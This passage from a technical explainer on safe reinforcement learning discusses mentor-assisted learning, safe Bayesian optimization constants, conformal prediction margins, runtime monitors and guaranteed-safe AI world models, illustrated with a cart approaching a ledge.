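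The promise is useful when the old policy is acceptable and the reward includes everything that matters. It applies to the first learned policy, not π0, because the log exists only if the baseline has already run in the same environment.

### Asking a mentor

A person can also supply safe actions one at a time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a program that sees a new situation at each step and either picks an action or asks a mentor. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and takes that action.

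Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these chances. The program never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus its own. If the mentor has a 99% chance of surviving and the regret is 5 percentage points, the program has a 94% chance.

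The program must be able to apply the mentor's answers to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", meaning that using the mentor's answer from another situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The program does not need to be given the value of L.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the program asks the mentor at a shrinking share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

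The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 sections, a run of a million steps and L = 1, a program that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong guess adds a risk of about 1 in 40,000 on average, but the program makes roughly 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

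### How often the program has to ask

The program can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, a mentor may always brake when the cart comes within some fixed distance of the ledge. If the mentor drives on at 5 metres and brakes at 2, the braking distance lies between 2 and 5, and each further answer can narrow that range. For a class like this, Plaut and colleagues also require that the situations not be concentrated in a few places.

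The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random moments, and also whenever it plans an action that the mentor has not chosen when asked about a similar enough situation. At the first step there are no earlier questions, so it always asks. The mentor therefore chooses the first action, and the program needs no model of the environment.

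For a run of T steps in which n numbers describe each situation, the regret is at most of the order

T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

and the number of questions is at most of the order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T.

As T grows, the regret and the share of steps with a question slowly shrink to zero. The table shows the powers of T for a run of a million steps, leaving out logarithms and constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
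|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The logarithm multiplies the regret by about 14, which makes the bound 0.87 with two numbers. With four, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. These are upper limits, so a real program might do much better.

At ten decisions a second, the cart takes 28 hours to complete a million steps, and asking a question at 25% of them means 2.5 questions a second. A driver at the controls could supply that many answers by driving, but a supervisor on call could not. Halving the share of steps with a question would require a run about 1,000 times as long.

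The guarantee also depends on the mentor being safe, since a program that matches an unsafe mentor is unsafe too. Plaut and colleagues write that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

### When mistakes are permanent and reward matters

The 2024 algorithm only avoids catastrophe. A program that must also do its job has to account for where its actions lead, because a harmless action can still take it to a state from which it can never earn much reward. Plaut and colleagues treat this case in their sequel on irreversible dynamics. The program gets a single run without resets, the environment may have infinitely many states, and regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the program's when both start from the same state.

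They prove that an algorithm exists whose average regret per step and share of steps spent asking a mentor for help both shrink to zero. This settles a question they had left open in 2024. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, the algorithm asks before it acts, and a good mentor picks the action that leads to Heaven.

The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier setting also earns high reward in this one. This is probably partly because the earlier algorithm gets no feedback on how safe its actions are. Its guarantee has to hold for every measure of success that satisfies local generalization, so the algorithm has to copy the mentor closely almost everywhere, and a close copy earns about as much reward as the mentor.

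Progress is slow here too, because the total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of values that describe a state. With n = 2, the average loss per step over a million steps is about a tenth of the reward scale, ignoring constants.

The theorem's guarantee is also limited because it measures regret against the mentor. If the operator always brakes at 8 metres, a program that brakes at 8 metres has no regret, even if 3 metres would be safe and faster. Plaut and colleagues point to a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the program can do better than its mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result also assumes a finite number of states, so given enough time the program can ask about every one.

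## What happens when the starting assumptions are false?

Every remedy so far replaces the assumption that the first policy is safe with another assumption. Engineers assume that the brakes achieve some minimum performance, that the operator can recover from any state, or, in SOOPER's case, that the simulator's error is no larger than a stated amount. If that assumption is false, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the real machine.

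*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires prior knowledge that is broad enough to contain the true dynamics and informative enough to certify at least one safe policy. A wider set of possible models is more likely to contain the true dynamics but less likely to certify a safe policy. Before the first run, engineers have no data from the machine to check whether the set is wide enough.

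### When the first warning is the accident

In the earlier example, the state x must stay between −1 and 1, and the next state is a·x plus noise of at most 0.05. The engineers believed that a was between 0 and 4, so the largest safe start was 0.2375. If a is really 6, the next state from there is about 1.43, far outside the permitted range, even though the check was correct for every a between 0 and 4.

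This outcome shows that the set is wrong, since no a up to 4 could have produced it. But from this start the models allow every outcome from −0.05 to 1, and any outcome above 1 breaks the safety rule, so the engineers can't discover that their upper limit on a is too low without breaking that rule.

A start at 0.1 would have been better. The models then predict a next state of at most 0.45, but with a = 6 it is between 0.55 and 0.65, which refutes the set of models while x is still well inside the permitted range. This start is safe for any a up to 9.5, so the engineers gain some protection against a false assumption by starting at a smaller x than the assumption allows. The protection is limited, because a = 15 would break the rule even from 0.1. A small test also can't reveal that a system behaves differently at larger values of x, like a cart whose brakes weaken at speed.

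### Constants that nobody can look up

SafeOpt relies on numbers that engineers must supply, including the Lipschitz constant L, the noise limit, the kernel's length scale (how far apart two settings can be and still have similar scores), and a bound B on the function's norm (a measure of its size and roughness). *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports experiments in which some of these numbers are wrong.

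SafeOpt's original theorem made the error bars impractically wide, but a newer formula sets their width on either side of the prediction, in standard deviations, at

B + (R/√λ) × √(2 × ln(D/δ)),

where R limits the noise, λ is the noise variance that the statistical model assumes, δ is the permitted chance of error, and D grows as measurements accumulate. With B = 10 and R, λ and δ all equal to 0.01, the result stays between about 10.4 and 11.4 for the first twenty measurements. Almost all of it comes from B.

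In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) write that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable value for B, the bound on the norm, from what they usually know about a real machine. In every implementation they knew of, the width was set by hand instead of calculated from the formula, usually at 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations.

To measure the effect, the team generated 100 functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each, with 20 trials per run. They scored performance from 0% (the safety threshold) to 100% (the best possible value).

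| Width of the error bars | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Formula, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Formula, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Formula, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With the correct bound, SafeOpt was safe in every run. With a bound four times too small, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs on the worst function (13.4%) included an unsafe trial, although the theorem would guarantee at most 1%. The average over all functions was 0.859%, but an engineer has one machine and can't know in advance whether it resembles the worst function.

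A wrong length scale also caused violations. When it was four times too long, 12.57% of all runs had a violation. The paper also reports a rate of 943 in 10,000, or 9.43%, for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one of these figures is wrong, but both are far above 1%.

Researchers still fix numbers by hand. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that most algorithms use a fixed width, which undercuts their guarantees in practice. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) adds that many teams also fix the kernel's settings in advance, and that it isn't always clear how to choose them for an unknown function.

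### A constant that engineers can argue about

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which doesn't use the norm for safety. After a trial at setting x with measured score y, another setting x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L × (distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where E is a limit on the measurement error and h is the safety threshold. If E and L are valid and the starting set is safe, every trial is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process only decides which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel can slow the search but can't cause a violation. In the same experiments, LoSBO had no violations, failed to get started in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%.

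These results used a valid L, which the team calculated from the test functions and then increased by 10%. A wrong L would undo the guarantee. The earlier cart approaches the ledge at 2 m/s and must stop with at least 0.3 metres to spare. With L = 1, a first run that brakes 8 metres from the ledge is enough to certify every braking point down to 3 metres as safe. But if the last three metres of floor are damp, the brakes might slow the cart there by only half the usual 0.8 m/s every second. A cart that braked at 3 metres on its second run would then need 5 metres to stop, so it would fall. The first run could not reveal this danger because the cart stopped before the damp part.

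With L = 2, which is correct for this floor, the next two braking points would be 5.5 and 4.25 metres. The cart would stop with 3 metres to spare at the first and half a metre at the second. After allowing for measurement error, no closer braking point would pass the test.

L may not be easier to find than B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the two are similarly difficult to estimate, and proposes an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm from data. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) prefers L as more intuitive to estimate, but its guarantee requires both L and a safe starting set to be known.

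Estimating either number from the machine's own data brings back the first-policy problem, because the trials that supply the data must already be safe. But people can at least discuss L in physical terms. Someone who has walked on the floor may object to L = 1, whereas nobody can tell by looking at a floor whether its norm is 2.5 or 10.

### Error bars from held-out data

Conformal prediction replaces assumed error bars with measured ones. Engineers set aside calibration data, which they don't use to train the model, and record how far off the model's predictions are on it. Suppose they have 19 recorded errors and want a limit that the next error will stay within with 90% probability. They sort the errors and use the 18th smallest as the limit.

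This works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The argument holds however bad the model is, without a smoothness constant or the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. It requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 is equally likely. As with SafeCARL, the limit is infinite until enough errors have been recorded, nine in this example, so it is no use before the first run.

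*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with reachable sets in a system called ReCORS. A neural network predicts the state at each step of a run, and conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction. If no forbidden state lies within the margins, the run's starting state counts as verified.

The margins have to hold at all steps together. One option is to divide the permitted 10% chance of error among the steps. For a 50-step run, each step gets 0.2%, which requires at least 499 calibration runs. ReCORS used 1,000 and then checked 2,000 new starts. Its theorem gives a probability of safety of at least

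(share of starts verified − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95,

where 0.03 allows for the limited number of starts. Even if all 2,000 pass, the guarantee is only about 83%. The theorem also assumes that the margins hold 90% of the time from each start separately, while ordinary conformal prediction promises this only on average over starts. Subtracting the 10% instead of multiplying by 0.9 would avoid this assumption and would hardly change the result when every start passes.

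Ma and colleagues compared ReCORS with five other learning methods in seven simulated settings. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, none of the others had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS could guarantee a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps. In the drone tasks, two of the others had guarantees that lasted about as long as ReCORS's, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. In other tasks, some methods earned more reward than ReCORS but were always much less safe. In runs far longer than the verifier could check, ReCORS had either far fewer safety violations than the others or about as few as the best of them.

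ReCORS does not protect its first policy, however. It trains its first model on randomly chosen actions, as SPICE and VELM do. The final guarantee applies to one policy, and the calibration runs must come from that policy. By the time engineers have the 83% figure, the policy has already run 1,000 times without a guarantee, which is harmless only in a simulator.

### A safe policy can supply misleading data

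A margin calibrated on data from a trusted policy can fail completely when it is used to protect a new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below 0. In the model, a command u changes x at the rate u, so positive commands move x away from danger. The actual rate is −(1 + x)u, so commands move x in the opposite direction.

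The calibration policy always sends the command −0.3. This increases x in reality, and every calibration run is safe. The model's errors in these runs give a 90% limit of 1.34. The new controller uses this limit as its margin, so its command must be at least 1.34 − 0.5x. In the model, such a command pushes the state strongly away from danger, but in reality it pushes the state towards danger. Even from x = 1, the state drops below zero before a third of the run is over. The model's error also exceeds the 90% limit in every run, because it grows with the size of the command and the new commands are much larger than the old ones.

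Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this problem by adding an allowance for the change of policy. Suppose that changing the margin by 1 can change the model's error by at most κ. If the current margin is r and the latest calibration gives a limit q, the next margin must be at least

q + κ × |next margin − r|.

With r = 1, q = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, the next margin is about 0.62 instead of 0.5. Each new policy then keeps the guaranteed level of safety, with high confidence in the calibration data. But κ depends on Lipschitz constants of the real dynamics, and its formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. The method therefore requires some of the knowledge that conformal prediction seemed to make unnecessary.

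One test used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the error was supposed to stay within the margin in 90% of runs. With a single calibration at the start, it did so in only 66.8%. Recalibrating after every update without the allowance raised this to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. None of the three methods hit the safety limit around any obstacle, so missing the 90% target doesn't always lead to an accident. A single calibration worked well on a pendulum task.

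The environment may also react to the new policy. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, study vehicles or robots that respond to one another. If a cart starts keeping farther from people, for example, they may cross in front of it more often, and earlier records of their behaviour no longer apply. Binny and Dixit recalibrate after each change and prove that the process settles down if the reactions are weak enough. In simulations with two or three moving agents, this improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also adds an allowance for the change, because updating the margins may invalidate the guarantee.

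A change of policy doesn't necessarily invalidate the guarantee. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) reports violations below the allowed rate in tests on film ratings and chemical reactions, even though the training and calibration data came from different policies. But these methods don't provide a safe π0. Binny and Dixit collect their first data with a controller that has no safety margin, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do not require their first policy to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) assumes that a safe initial policy exists.

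### Wider margins

Adding a margin to a doubtful assumption works when the margin covers the error, but it can make the method too cautious to be useful. In the SafeOpt experiments, doubling the correct norm bound kept every run safe but prevented 68% of them from getting started. Choosing a margin also requires some idea of how wrong the assumption might be. Engineers can judge what it would mean for a floor to be twice as slippery as expected, but nobody knows what a cautious norm bound would be.

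A margin can even make things worse if the model is wrong about the direction of an effect. In the reversed-steering example, increasing the margin from 1.34 to 2 would make the controller push harder towards danger.

### Alarms for a wrong model

Another option is to check the assumptions while the machine runs. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm for a learned safety certificate. The certificate gives each state a danger score B that is never negative and is at least 1 in every forbidden state. It is valid if the score never rises on average from one step to the next. If the certificate is valid, a machine that starts at B = 0.1 has at least a 90% chance of never entering a forbidden state.

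The monitor treats each step as a bet against the certificate. It starts with 1 unit of evidence and multiplies it at each step by

1 + λ × (rise in B),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the outcome. If the certificate is valid, the evidence can't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

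The alarm may still come too late. Suppose the certificate is wrong and B rises by 0.02 at every step, from 0.1. With λ = 2, the evidence grows by 4% per step and takes 77 steps to reach 20. But B reaches 1 after 45 steps, when the machine may already be in a forbidden state. With λ = 5, the alarm goes off after 32 steps, when B is 0.74. Larger bets trigger the alarm sooner, but with λ = 5, the evidence could become negative if B can fall by more than 0.2 in one step, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Cao and colleagues adjust the bets to the data for this reason.

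They state that the monitor looks for evidence against the certificate rather than directly predicting unsafe states. In a test on a robot policy that turns camera images and instructions into movements, the monitor together with a prepared intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. It took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a failure detector calibrated on successful runs can raise few false alarms and still miss real failures. Conformal prediction limits how often the detector interrupts a good run, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will detect a bad one or that the intervention will be safe. Raising the threshold to get fewer interruptions can hide a decline in safety.

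*Physical AI* notes that "detection alone cannot prevent harm". After detecting a false assumption, the machine must still be able to recover, and its backup must not depend on the same assumption. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. If the cart's planner and its emergency brake both assume b = 1, weak brakes will make both fail. A rope would still stop the cart because it doesn't depend on b.

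### Starting where mistakes are cheap

With a rope or a foam pit, engineers can also test an assumption before anyone relies on it. LoSBO needs a Lipschitz constant, and estimating one safely seems to require already knowing it. If a fall into the foam only wastes a run, engineers can measure how the cart stops from many distances and then move to the real ledge. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends methods that tolerate a few crashes when a crash damages nothing, since they allow bolder exploration and may find better policies.

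The measurements are valid at the ledge only if the cart behaves there as it did above the foam. Measurements taken on a dry floor don't show how the cart will behave on a damp one. Engineers could wet the test floor, but only if they think of dampness. The approach therefore works best when the test setting uses the same machine on the same surface and removes only the consequences of failure.

### Environments without a credible starting set

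For the cart, engineers can at least list what might go wrong with the brakes and the floor. A household robot may meet children, pets, glass tables and gas cookers, as well as people who change their behaviour because of the robot. Nobody can write down a set of models for such an environment and be confident that it includes the real one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes an approach that would extend proofs of safety to much more general AI systems. It has three parts: a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states what must not happen; and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model should cover every possible future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, overestimate their range. The conservative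 model in the cart example does the same on a much smaller scale.

The scale makes it hard to meet both requirements for prior knowledge. Suppose the robot has to open a door. If the world model allows for a toddler behind the door, the verifier may reject every policy that opens it. If the model leaves out toddlers, the verifier can approve such a policy, but the proof doesn't apply when a toddler is there. Standing still isn't always safe either, for example when the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

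Researchers have proposed ways to build better world models, but they have not yet built a model of a home that would support such a proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists candidates ranging from probabilistic models of cause and effect to simplified physical laws with proven accuracy, and says that they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model alongside a simpler, verifiable version, and correct both when its behaviour departs from the specification. The paper's supporting evidence includes learned models with measurable errors and guaranteed improvements to existing policies. But an agent that refines its model by interacting with the environment still has to act before the model is accurate.

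The best answer to this objection in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that a world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A specification might require only that the robot's arm never press on anything with more than 20 newtons of force. Engineers could prove this from a model of the arm and its motors, with very few assumptions about the home, and the proof would cover the first policy too. But a robot can turn on a gas tap with less force than that, and proving that it never does so dangerously would require a model of the kitchen.
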